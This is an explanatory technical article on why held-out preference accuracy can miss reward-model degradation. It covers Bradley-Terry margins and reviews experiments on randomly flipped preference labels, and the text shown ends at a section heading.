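# Why held-out preference accuracy can miss serious reward model degradation

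## Preference pairs, reward models and held-out accuracy

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score estimating how much people would like the response. Developers need one because training a language model produces far more responses than any team of annotators could read. They collect a limited number of human judgements, fit a reward model to them, and then use its scores to train the language model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

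Developers usually evaluate a reward model by measuring how often it gives the higher score to the response an annotator preferred, using pairs of responses held out of training. This accuracy can stay nearly constant while the reward model becomes much worse. Wrong preference labels are one common cause.

### From a prompt to a trained policy

A preference pair starts with a prompt and two responses, often sampled from the policy, which is the language model that the developers want to improve. An annotator reads both responses and picks one. In *Lecture 2* of a course on RLHF, Lambert gives the example of a prompt for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One response cites Rayleigh scattering, in which the atmosphere scatters short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The other attributes the colour to the way light interacts with "the atmosphere and stuff". The annotator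 picks the Rayleigh answer, which becomes the preferred response, and the vague answer becomes the rejected one.

Preference labels usually come from people, a carefully prompted language model, or both, according to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026). Annotators can also rank more than two responses at once. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had contractors rank between four and nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs. Their labellers agreed about 73% of the time. So these labels are judgements, and some are poor. For example, a labeller may reward a confident tone even when the answer is wrong, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

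The reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Developers read that number at the response's final token (a word or piece of a word).

A reward model has two main uses. In best-of-n selection, the policy produces n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. This leaves the policy unchanged. In policy-gradient training, the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. The common algorithms are PPO (proximal policy optimisation), RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) and GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). They differ, among other things, in the baseline they compare scores against.

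### The Bradley-Terry loss

A label records only which response won. To get from wins to scores, the fitting needs a rule that connects the two, and the usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from a 1952 statistics paper on paired comparisons. It assumes that the log-odds of preferring one response to another equal the difference between their rewards. For two responses with rewards r_1 and r_2:

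P(response 1 preferred) = σ(r_1 − r_2), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ turns any difference into a probability. A difference of zero gives 0.5, and large positive differences give probabilities close to 1.

Training then looks for the parameters that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Write r_w for the score of the preferred ("winning") response and r_l for the score of the rejected ("losing") one. The loss for a single pair is

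loss = −log σ(r_w − r_l)

and training minimises its average over the dataset. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this, accurately, as logistic regression on reward differences.

Suppose a half-trained reward model scores the Rayleigh answer 2.1 and the vague answer 0.9. The difference is 1.2, so the predicted probability that an annotator prefers the Rayleigh answer is σ(1.2) = 0.77, and the loss is −log 0.77, or about 0.26. If someone recorded the label backwards, the difference enters the loss as −1.2, the recorded choice has a predicted probability of only 0.23, and the loss is 1.46. The size of the loss's slope, 1 − σ(r_w − r_l), determines how strongly the pair pushes the parameters. It is 0.23 with the correct label and 0.77 with the reversed one, so at this point in training the wrong label pushes the parameters more than three times as hard as the right one would,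 and in the opposite direction.

### Ranking accuracy and reward margin

Ranking accuracy is the share of labelled pairs in which the reward model scores the preferred response higher. The reward margin of a pair, r_w − r_l, is the score of the preferred response minus the score of the rejected one. Accuracy depends only on the sign of each margin, so margins of 3 and 0.003 each count as one correct pair.

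Here are the scores of two invented reward models on the same four pairs. Reward model A:

| Pair | Preferred | Rejected | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1.8 | −0.4 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.7 | −0.5 |

Reward model B:

| Pair | Preferred | Rejected | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.10 |
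| 4 | 0.40 | 0.47 | −0.07 |

A and B both get three pairs out of four right, so both have an accuracy of 75%. The mean margin is 1.5 for A and 0.05 for B. On the first pair, A's scores imply a 92% chance that an annotator picks the preferred response, and B's imply 54%. The average loss, which is what training minimises, is 0.33 for A and 0.67 for B. B therefore does barely better than a reward model that gives every response the same score, which would have a loss of 0.69.

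Small margins alone don't make B the worse reward model. If B's scores were simply A's divided by 30, the two models would rank every possible pair of responses identically, and multiplying B's scores by 30 would recover A's. But B's margin is about 17 times smaller than A's on pair 1 and 110 times smaller on pair 2, so B is not just a scaled-down version of A. An error of 0.03 in either score would reverse pair 2 for B, while A's ranking would survive an error of 2.1. The comparison depends on the size of the margins relative to the errors in the scores, and neither accuracy nor the average margin gives that ratio on its own.

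### What shifting and stretching the scores changes

Scores from a Bradley-Terry reward model have no natural zero. Adding 5 to the score of every response to one prompt does not change the differences between those scores, so the loss, margins, accuracy and best-of-n choice stay the same. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt. Ouyang and colleagues used this freedom to shift their scores so that responses written by their labellers averaged zero.

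The exception is selection across prompts. Developers sometimes score a large pool of responses to many prompts and keep the best overall as training data. In Lambert's example of five prompts with four responses each, the five highest scores include two responses to the third prompt and none to the fifth. Adding 0.3 to every score for the fifth prompt would bring two of its responses into the top five and remove the first prompt's only one, even though the rankings within each prompt stay the same.

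In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) took six open reward models and subtracted from each score the average score of other responses to the same prompt, which leaves accuracy unchanged. They then kept the highest-scoring 30% of a pool of responses that humans had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. The average rating of the kept responses fell for all six reward models, by between 0.07 and 0.33 points. The subtraction made the reward models less useful only for this kind of selection.

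Multiplying all scores by a positive number, unlike adding a constant, changes the predicted probabilities. It preserves the rankings, so accuracy and best-of-n choices stay the same. Tripling the scores of the two sky answers raises the margin from 1.2 to 3.6 and the predicted probability from 0.77 to 0.97. Dividing the original scores by three lowers the probability to 0.60.

Stretching also alters policy-gradient training, because the reward is usually only half of what the policy maximises. The other half is a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from a reference model, normally the policy as it was before this training began. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over responses that the policy samples, of the log of the ratio between the policy's probability for the response and the reference model's. It is zero when the two agree and grows as the policy favours responses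 that the reference model would rarely produce. The policy maximises

average reward − β × KL divergence

where β sets the price of moving. Multiplying the rewards by c has the same effect on the best policy as dividing β by c. If a reward model's scores shrink to a third of their old size and β stays at 0.05, the policy trains as if β had been 0.15 all along, and it will stay closer to where it started.

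Some training set-ups remove this dependence. GRPO, which Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), samples a group of responses to one prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Rewards of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 become −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60, and so do rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6, because the scale cancels. GRPO also keeps the KL penalty as a separate term in the loss, so the balance with β no longer depends on the reward model's units. RLOO, in the version that Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes, includes the penalty in the reward. However, dividing by the standard deviation enlarges noise along with signal. If four scores differ only by random error, GRPO still rescales them to have a standard deviation of 1.

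So a uniform change of scale is mostly a nuisance, and developers often normalise it away. Uneven shrinkage like B's is more serious because no single multiplier can undo it.

### Why accuracy became the standard measure

Developers normally set aside part of their labelled pairs before training, then measure accuracy on this held-out split to test the reward model on examples it could not have memorised. Ouyang and colleagues also split their data by user, so that no user's prompts appeared in both the training and test sets. A held-out split still comes from the same annotators and software as the training data, so it can contain the same mistakes.

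A public benchmark is a fixed set of prompts and responses, with the better responses already marked, on which anyone can score a reward model. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) built RewardBench, the first widely used one. Its successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), has 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality, precise instruction following, maths, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several right answers (Ties). In the first five, each prompt comes with one right response and three wrong ones, and the reward model must give the right one the top score. Random guessing would score 25%, compared with 50% on pairs. The score for Ties, which has prompts such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow, depends only partly on accuracy. It also depends on whether the margin between right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones.

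Measuring accuracy takes only labels and one pass of the reward model over each response, with no policy training. Malik and colleagues evaluated over 100 reward models on their benchmark but ran PPO with only 17. Accuracy also depends only on the order of the scores, which made A and B look alike but also lets researchers compare reward models whose scores run from −1 to 1 with others whose scores run from −20 to 20.

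There is still good reason to care about how a reward model orders responses. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) call accuracy "a natural yardstick" because it indicates how likely an increase in the learned reward is to increase the true reward, though they argue that accuracy is not enough. Their formal definition compares the reward model's ranking with the ranking under the true reward, which developers cannot access. The accuracy developers measure is agreement with labels. Most newer benchmarks still use accuracy on pairs, and it is the primary metric in *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for legal questions.

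Developers value a reward model for the responses it helps them select or train a policy to produce. Here, a reward model is degraded if best-of-n selection or policy-gradient training with it gives worse responses than the same procedure would give with a reward model fitted to sound labels. Its accuracy may or may not drop as well.

A scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, went unnoticed for months after release, until someone inspected the data by hand. Correcting the ratings changed which response was preferred in nearly half of all examples (Wu, 2026, *Aligning to Illusions*). How far can errors like these degrade a reward model before its held-out accuracy changes noticeably, and what could developers measure that would change sooner?

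## Why flipped labels shrink reward margins but often leave the ranking intact

Random flips are the easiest labelling error to analyse. Every pair has the same chance ε of having its label reversed, whether because an annotator occasionally clicks the wrong button or because a script swaps the preferred and rejected columns in some rows. Real errors are rarely this uniform, but this simple case explains much of why reward margins can shrink while accuracy stays about the same.

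### How flips change the margin

Take one pair, and let p be the probability that an annotator prefers the better response, meaning the one that more than half of annotators would pick. The dataset can record a win for that response in two ways. Either the annotator prefers it and the label survives, which has probability p(1 − ε), or the annotator prefers the other response and the label flips, which has probability (1 − p)ε. The sum is the probability of a recorded win:

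p' = p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

Subtracting one half from both sides makes the effect easier to see:

p' − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

Flipping labels multiplies every preference's distance from one half by the same factor. At a flip rate of 30% the factor is 0.4, so a response that 90% of annotators prefer wins 66% of its recorded comparisons. The factor is positive as long as the flip rate is below 50%, so the better response still wins more often than it loses.

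The margin follows from the loss. Suppose a reward model sees this pair many times and can give it any margin m. Its average loss is −p' log σ(m) − (1 − p') log σ(−m), and the slope of that expression is σ(m) − p'. The loss is lowest where the slope is zero, which is where σ(m) = p', or

m = logit(p') = log(p' / (1 − p'))

This is positive whenever p' is above one half. A reward model that could fit every pair this well would rank all of them the same way after 30% random flips as after none, and it would have exactly the same accuracy on any test set. Its margins would look very different:

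| p | No flips | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 1.52 | 1.05 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 2.11 | 1.35 | 0.83 | 0.40 |

If q is the preference probability that corresponds to half the clean margin, the margin halves at the flip rate ε where p' = q. Solving for ε gives (p − q)/(2p − 1), which simplifies to q(1 − q). For p = 0.9, the clean margin is log 9, half of it is log 3, and q is 0.75, so the margin halves at 0.75 × 0.25, or about 19% flips. For a near tie, q is close to one half and the required flip rate is close to 25%. For p = 0.99, it is only 8%. Since q(1 − q) can't exceed a quarter, no margin in an ideal fit takes more than 25% flips to halve. Wu measured halving rates of 16% and 33% in two trained reward models, and the second exceeds this limit because real networks don't follow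 the ideal curve exactly.

Large margins shrink most because p' can't rise above 1 − ε. At 30% flips, no margin can exceed log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, even for a response that everyone prefers. The margin at p = 0.99 is about 11 times the margin at p = 0.6 with clean labels, but about 5 times with 30% flips, so no single multiplier restores the old margins. A developer who knew ε could still recover them using p = (p' − ε)/(1 − 2ε), which turns 0.66 back into 0.9.

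### What an intact ranking guarantees

In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call a learned reward rank-preserving if it scores one response above another whenever the true reward does. They prove that the best policy under a rank-preserving reward, with the usual KL penalty, earns a higher average true reward than the reference policy. This holds as long as the responses are not all equally good and the reference policy gives each one a nonzero probability.

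The theorem guarantees some improvement over keeping the reference policy, but not as much as clean labels would have given. A reward model whose margins had all shrunk a thousandfold would still preserve the ranking, yet at an ordinary β the policy would hardly move from the reference.

The derivation of logit(p') also treats each pair's margin as independent, but a real reward model gives each response one score, so the margins have to add up. Suppose response A's true reward is 4.4 higher than D's, B's is 2.2 higher than C's, and C's is 2.0 higher than D's, which puts A above B by 0.2. If 30% of labels are flipped at random, A's margin over D shrinks to 0.82, while B's margin over C shrinks to 0.66 and C's over D to 0.63, which together put B above D by 1.29. If the dataset contains only these three pairs, the fitted scores rank B above A, and more labels would not correct this.

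Balanced comparisons avoid these reversals. If every response is compared with every other equally often, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by their total wins, and random flips do not change that order. Preference datasets are far from balanced, because most responses appear in only one pair. Their scores are related through the network's learned features, so it is hard to say how often reversals happen in practice.

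### Why accuracy falls anyway

A finite dataset gives a much more ordinary reason for lost accuracy. Each flipped dataset contains less information than a clean one of the same size. Fisher information, the standard measure of how much an observation reveals about an unknown quantity, equals here the squared slope of p' with respect to the margin, divided by the label's variance, p'(1 − p'). For a near tie the variance stays at about a quarter, while flips multiply the slope by 1 − 2ε. The information per label therefore shrinks by

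(1 − 2ε)²

With 10% flips, a near-tie label carries 64% of the information of a clean one. This falls to 36% at 20% flips and 16% at 30%, so 100,000 pairs with 30% flips provide roughly as much information about near ties as 16,000 clean pairs. Clear pairs lose an even larger share of their information about the margin. At p = 0.9, a label with 30% flips carries about 6% of the clean information. Their rankings are still safer, because their shrunken margin is four times that of a pair with p = 0.6 at the same flip rate.

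Suppose many annotators label the same pair, each preferring the better response with probability p = 0.6, and a majority vote decides the ranking. The vote needs about 65 labels to be right 95% of the time without flips, and about 420 when 30% of labels are flipped. Reward models rarely get many labels for the same pair, so they have to pool evidence from pairs with similar features, but the arithmetic is much the same.

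The effect on accuracy therefore depends heavily on dataset size. With 300,000 pairs, 16% of the information may still be enough to rank most responses correctly, so accuracy barely changes. With 5,000 pairs, 16% is equivalent to 800 pairs, which may be too few. A weak pretrained model also tends to run short of data sooner, because it starts with cruder features and needs more pairs to learn which ones annotators care about.

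Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, give a bound that shows how near ties raise the cost of estimation error. They measure regret, the true reward lost by picking the response with the highest learned score instead of the best one. Up to a constant, regret is at most

E^(1/(3 − 2α))

where E is the average squared error of the learned rewards and α, between 0 and 1, is larger when the best response is seldom nearly tied with a rival. Take E = 0.001 and ignore the constant. The bound is about 0.1 when α is close to 0, 0.03 when α is 0.5, and 0.001 when α is close to 1. The same estimation error can cost far more where close calls are common.

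A simulation in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) separates the shrinkage from the loss of information. The paper studies a method that trains a policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model but with the same Bradley-Terry loss. Its simulations use a linear model, in which a response's score is a weighted sum of its features. The direction of the weight vector determines how the model ranks every pair, and its length sets the size of the margins. If the features are spread symmetrically and the data are unlimited, random flips shorten the vector without changing its direction.

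With finite data, flipped labels also turned the fitted reward vector further from the true one. Averaged over flip rates from 10% to 40%, the angle between the two was 0.38 radians (about 22 degrees), compared with 0.15 radians for a fit to the correct labels. Adjusting the loss for an overall flip rate cut the total error, which counts both length and direction, from 0.63 to 0.41 of the true vector's length. The adjustment could restore lost margin this way, but the angle stayed at 0.38 radians because it could not recover the information lost to the flipped labels.

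The size of the turn also fits the formula. Estimation error usually falls with the square root of the number of pairs, so reducing the information to (1 − 2ε)² of its original amount should multiply the error by 1/(1 − 2ε). That factor averages 2.6 over the four flip rates, and the ratio of the simulated angles is also about 2.6. This is closer agreement than we would expect from an approximation for near ties.

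Neural networks can also memorise individual wrong labels. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) splits the average training loss on an example into a part from correct labels and a part from wrong ones, each weighted by how often it occurs. Training reduces both parts, so where wrong labels are frequent, some of the fall in loss comes from the network learning the errors. This damages the ranking in ways that the (1 − 2ε)² rule leaves out.

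### Order consistency and noisy labels

In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) ask when a reward model that agrees with noisy labels must also agree with the true ranking. They call agreement with the true ranking "order consistency" and argue that it is enough for choosing among responses, since any increasing transformation of the true reward gives the highest score to the same response.

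The theorem has three assumptions. First, annotators pick the truly better response with a probability that rises from one half towards 1 as the reward gap grows, which the Bradley-Terry model satisfies. Second, the reward model disagrees with at most a share δη of the noisy labels, where δ lies between 0 and 1 and η is below 0.15. Third, for all but a share κ of the reward gaps, annotators are right with probability at least η + √(1 − 3η + η²). Under these assumptions, the reward model orders at least a share 1 − 4η − κ − δ of pairs correctly.

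The theorem gives a weaker guarantee than simply adding the error rates. For a reward model that disagrees with 1% of the labels, the most favourable choice is η = 0.05 and δ = 0.2. The theorem then requires annotators to be right about 97% of the time, yet it guarantees only that the model orders at least 60% of pairs, minus κ, correctly. But a reward model can misorder a pair only if it disagrees with the label or the label is wrong, so 1% disagreement and 3% label error leave at most 4% of pairs misordered.

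Neither bound helps much when many labels are flipped at random. Because the flips are unpredictable, no reward model can agree with more than a share 1 − ε of fresh labels, so the theorem's second assumption cannot hold at flip rates of 15% or more. The argument that the ranking stays intact at 30% flips depends instead on p' staying above one half and on having enough data to detect that.

Sun and colleagues also trained reward models on 40,000 pairs with between 5% and 38% wrong labels and used them to pick the best of 500 responses. They measured the picks by gold reward, the score from a separate reward model that stood in for the truth. The gains shrank as the share of wrong labels rose. Bradley-Terry reward models did best when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong, but errors reduced their gains more than those of classifiers trained to predict whether a single response would win.

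*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, September 2026) tests noisy labels on a larger scale. Aouad and colleagues sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and grouped them into 300,000 pairs. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold rewards. In the noiseless dataset, the response with the higher gold reward always won. For the noisy dataset, they drew each winner at random using Bradley-Terry probabilities, and 33.6% of the labels differed from the noiseless ones.

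Aouad and colleagues then trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of these pairs. For each model, they found the value of n, up to 8,192, at which best-of-n selection raised the gold reward most. This peak gain grew in line with √(log M), where M is the number of training pairs. That curve explained about 99% of the variation with noiseless labels and 95% to 96% with noisy labels. They also prove that the same growth rate is achievable with Bradley-Terry noise, though the guaranteed gain depends on how strong the noise is. They suspect that more pairs are needed before the noise averages out.

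The pattern held with a third of the labels changed, but this gives little evidence about a bug that reverses a third of all labels regardless of how clear they are. The fit measures the shape of the growth, and gains could follow the same shape at a lower level. The changed labels were also much less disruptive than uniform flips, because Bradley-Terry draws put most of the disagreements on near ties. Two responses with almost equal gold rewards get the "wrong" label nearly half the time, while a pair with a gap of 3 gets it about 5% of the time. The better response always has a probability above one half of being preferred. The Bradley-Terry loss assumes exactly this randomness, so an ideal fit would recover the gold reward differences with no shrinkage.

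### Flips that do reverse the ranking

Real errors are seldom uniform across examples. Pan and colleagues point out that complex or ambiguous prompts draw more disagreement. They ran Cleanlab, a tool that looks for labels that conflict with a trained classifier's predictions, on five public datasets. It flagged 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% of HelpSteer, 6.1% of UltraFeedback, 39% of HH-RLHF and 48% of SHP. A flagged label may be a close call instead of a mistake, so the two highest figures are poor estimates of the flip rate. The results still suggest that noise varies a great deal between datasets.

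When errors cluster, the ranking of a pair depends on the flip rate for similar pairs, not the dataset average. Suppose 30% of all labels flip, but every flip falls on the closest 40% of pairs. The flip rate is then 75% for those pairs and zero for the clearer ones. For a close pair with p = 0.6, p' = 0.75 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.45, so an ideal reward model learns to prefer the worse response.

Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, which nearly destroyed the reward signal. Reversing the 30% with the largest margins left it largely intact. In the linear model, reversing the clear pairs should do more harm because, as Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu explain, clear pairs fix the weight vector's direction and close calls mostly fix its length. The discrepancy must come from something about trained networks or from how the pairs were sorted.

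Flips on close calls are also hard to find afterwards. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu consider a checker who knows the true p and must decide from a single label whether it was flipped, given even odds beforehand. The checker is wrong with probability 1 − p, which is 10% for a clear pair with p = 0.9 and 40% for a close one with p = 0.6.

Errors that favour one side can be harmless or serious, depending on what they correlate with. An annotator might pick the first response by mistake in 20% of the cases where the second is better, and never make the opposite mistake. If the software shuffles the order, the better response comes second half the time, so every pair has a 10% flip rate and the original formula applies. Nishimori and colleagues prove a general version of this result.

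They motivate it with annotators who favour GPT-4's responses over an older model's regardless of quality. That case seems different, because shuffling the order of the responses doesn't remove a preference for the text itself. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer the older model's answer, but 30% of those choices are recorded in GPT-4's favour. Only 18% of the labels for that pair have flipped, but the older model's answer now wins just 42% of the recorded comparisons, so the ranking is reversed.

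Errors like these don't average out. Suppose longer answers are better in 80% of pairs, and annotators always pick the longer one. Only 20% of the labels are wrong, but every label fits a preference for length, so a larger dataset would make the reward model more certain to learn that preference. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu simulated a milder case by tying flips to a feature unrelated to the true preference. Averaged over the same flip rates as before, the arrow ended up 0.59 radians from the truth, compared with 0.38 for random flips. Adjusting the loss for the overall flip rate again left the angle unchanged.

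## What happened when researchers flipped labels on purpose

Wu ran the most detailed flipping experiment, using HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human choices between two assistant replies, based on either helpfulness or harmlessness. Wu reversed a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the 160,800 training labels, left the 8,552 test pairs unchanged, and trained Bradley-Terry reward models on each version for one pass through the data. The base models were DeBERTa-v3-base, a text encoder with 86 million parameters, and Gemma-2-2B, a language model with 2 billion. To account for chance differences between training runs, Wu repeated each DeBERTa condition with five random seeds and each Gemma condition with three.

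### How far accuracy fell

For DeBERTa, accuracy on the untouched test pairs fell as follows:

| Labels flipped | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share of above-chance accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 5% |
| 20% | 2.5 | 14% |
| 30% | 4.5 | 26% |
| 50% | 17.4 | about 100% |

Wu describes accuracy as virtually unchanged while the reward margin halves. That is fair at 10% flips and arguable at 20%, but the raw drop understates the damage because a reward model that guesses still gets 50%. When half the labels are flipped, they carry no information about which response is better, so the 17.4 points lost there should be roughly the whole gain over guessing that clean labels had provided. Flipping 30% of the labels removes a quarter of that gain. Accuracy is insensitive to random flips, but it does fall as they increase, and the failure is fully visible at 50%.

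This assumes a clean accuracy of about 67%, which is consistent with the margins. The mean drop in a pair's margin from the clean condition to the 50% condition was 0.447 times the standard deviation of those drops. Margins in the 50% condition are close to zero, so the clean margins must have had nearly the same ratio of mean to standard deviation. A normal distribution with that ratio has 67% of its values above zero.

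A net change of 0.9 points can also come from much larger changes that mostly cancel. With 10% of the labels flipped, the reward models ordered 11.3% of the test pairs differently from models trained on clean labels. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, so about 6.1% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. With 30% flipped, 20.4% of pairs changed order, about 12% for the worse and 8% for the better. A developer who saw only the small drop in accuracy at 10% would probably not guess that so many pairs had changed order. Some of these changes would have happened without the flips, because any two training runs would disagree on some close pairs.

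### Other datasets and base models

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, had already run a broader version of the test, with four preference datasets and four base models. They measured how much of its peak accuracy each reward model kept when they flipped 30% of the training labels:

| Dataset | Opt-350m | TinyLlama-1B | Llama2-7B | Llama2-7B-chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 88.6% | 90.1% | 78.9% | 92.7% |
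| SafeRLHF | 92.6% | 94.4% | 84.9% | 90.7% |
| UltraFeedback | 95.0% | 95.4% | 93.3% | 93.6% |
| LMSYS | 94.9% | 95.4% | 94.6% | 92.4% |

Shen and colleagues conclude that all four datasets tolerate noise extremely well, but they report accuracy as a percentage of its peak, and random guessing would score high on that measure. If the peak is 67%, as for Wu's DeBERTa, guessing would keep 75% of it. A model that kept 95% would be 64% accurate and retain about four fifths of its advantage over chance, while one that kept 78.9% would be 53% accurate and retain less than a fifth. These conversions are only illustrative because the real peaks differ between datasets and base models, but the lowest figure in the table may well come from a reward model that had learned very little.

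The chat model's 92.7% on HH-RLHF is also hard to interpret. Its developers had already used part of that dataset in its RLHF training, which may partly explain why the model kept its accuracy.

Shen and colleagues also trained on fractions of each dataset, which allows a check on the information argument. By that argument, flipping 30% of labels should do about as much damage, for near ties, as discarding 84% of the data. On HH-RLHF, between 10% and 25% of the data was enough to reach more than 95% of the accuracy achieved with the full dataset, depending on the base model. But with 30% of labels flipped, none of the four base models reached 95% of full accuracy, and Llama2-7B fell to 79%. The flips seem to have done more damage than discarding data would have. Some of the gap may arise because clear pairs lose more than 84% of their information, and memorised wrong labels may explain more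 of it.

They found a similar tolerance on RewardBench, where scores for the Chat and Safety categories barely changed until they flipped 40% of labels. The harder chat questions and the reasoning questions gave little evidence either way, because most of these reward models did poorly on them even with clean labels.

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, appear to report much greater tolerance of label noise. They trained a Llama-3.1-8B reward model on HelpSteer2, where annotators grade each preference on seven levels from −3 to +3, using a loss designed for graded labels. To add noise, they replaced some labels with a level drawn at random. Average accuracy on RewardBench fell from 84.3% to 75.7% with half the labels replaced, and to 72.2% with three quarters replaced.

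Those replacement rates are higher than the equivalent flip rates because a random level has the opposite sign to the original preference only three times in seven and is a tie one time in seven. If a tie counts as half a flip, replacing half the labels amounts to flipping a quarter of them, and replacing three quarters amounts to flipping 37.5%.

The researchers also tested a milder error, moving labels up or down by one level. When they did this to every label, accuracy was 84.6%, slightly higher than with clean labels. This is less surprising given that moving a label by one level can turn a slight preference into a tie but can never reverse it.

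The same experiment shows how much results can vary between single training runs. Accuracy was 80.8% with 75% of the labels shifted and 84.6% with all of them shifted, an increase that the extra label noise doesn't plausibly explain. Accuracy fell by about the same amount, from 84.3% to 80.4%, when the researchers replaced a quarter of the labels at random, so that drop could be a real effect or chance. The 84.3% figure for clean labels also matches the paper's main experiment, which trained for eight epochs (passes through the data), while the runs with altered labels trained for five.

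*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) provides a third set of figures, for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy directly on preference pairs. The trained policy implies a reward for each response, based on how much more probable it makes that response than the reference model does, so researchers can still compute ranking accuracy. With a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and the HH-RLHF dataset, accuracy was 63.3% with clean labels and 58.5% with 30% of labels randomly flipped.

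Converting all three experiments to above-chance accuracy makes them easier to compare:

| Training set-up | Approximate flip rates | Share of above-chance accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa on HH-RLHF | 10%, 20%, 30% | 5%, 14%, 26% |
| Llama-3.1-8B on HelpSteer2 | 12.5%, 25%, 37.5% | 11%, 25%, 35% |
| Pythia-2.8B on HH-RLHF, with DPO | 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% | 8%, 3%, 36%, 47% |

Apart from the odd 3% figure, the results are fairly consistent. Flipping 10% of the labels removes about a tenth or less of the above-chance accuracy, and flipping 30% removes roughly a quarter to a third.

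Starting with a strong model can further reduce the loss of accuracy. *PaTaRM* (2025) includes a test of a generative reward model, which is a language model that reads both responses and writes out which is better. The model scored 81.4% on RewardBench before any preference training. Training raised this to 86.5% with clean labels and 87.2% with 20% of labels flipped, so the flips did no visible harm. With 50% flipped, the labels carried no information, and training on them destroyed the model's existing ability: accuracy fell to 53% within 32 steps and ended at chance.

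### What the halved margins mean

Wu averaged the reward margin over the test pairs at each flip rate and fitted an S-shaped curve to the decline. The average margin on that curve halves when 16.3% of labels are flipped for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma.

In an ideal fit, the margin halves at about 24% flips for a pair with p = 0.67 and at 16.3% for a pair with p = 0.94. DeBERTa's lower figure would make sense if the clearest pairs contribute most of the average margin. For example, if 40% of pairs had p = 0.94 and the rest were toss-ups, an ideal reward model would have an accuracy of about 68%, and its average margin would halve at 16.3% flips. Real data are messier, but the DeBERTa result doesn't require a different theory.

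Gemma's estimated halving point of 32.6% flips is harder to explain, because an ideal fit would lose half its margin by 25%. The exact estimate depends on the shape of the fitted curve, since Wu trained no reward models between 30% and 50% flips. Even so, it implies that Gemma kept roughly half its margin at 30% flips, where an ideal fit would have kept at most 40%.

Wu suggests that larger reward models may tolerate more corruption. Comparing DeBERTa with Gemma can't establish this, because the models also differ in architecture, pretraining and learning rate. Shen and colleagues' results also give the idea little support. On HH-RLHF and SafeRLHF, the 7-billion-parameter base model kept a smaller share of its accuracy than the 350-million- and 1-billion-parameter models.

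A halved margin is also weak evidence of a worse policy. If every margin had shrunk by exactly half, a developer could restore them by doubling the scores. Afsharrad and colleagues treat small margins as an improvement, at least on pairs that the reward model gets wrong. On RewardBench, their model's errors had an average margin of 0.50, compared with 3.83 for an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model trained on the same data. Both papers compare raw scores, and the labels or the loss can change the scale of those scores without changing how useful they are.

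The distribution of margins is more informative. With clean labels, 39% of Wu's test predictions were confident and correct. With half the labels flipped, almost none were, but confident mistakes had not become more common. Shen and colleagues saw the same pattern as they flipped more labels, with predicted probabilities clustering around 0.5. As the theory of random flips predicts, the reward models became less confident overall rather than learning the opposite preferences.

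The bunching happened fastest on HH-RLHF and LMSYS. Shen and colleagues suspect that the HH-RLHF labels were already noisy, and Pan and colleagues' Cleanlab scan, which flagged 39% of them, supports this. Wu's 0% condition therefore already contained errors. Wu puts the existing error rate at 10% to 15%, citing 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its annotators. That looks too low, because if both groups made independent mistakes at the same rate, 63% agreement would imply an error rate of about 25%. Flipping another 10% of labels at random would then raise the total to about 30%. Much of this "error" is probably honest disagreement over close calls, but Wu's experiment still measures the effect of adding noise to a noisy dataset.

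### Reward models trained on pure noise

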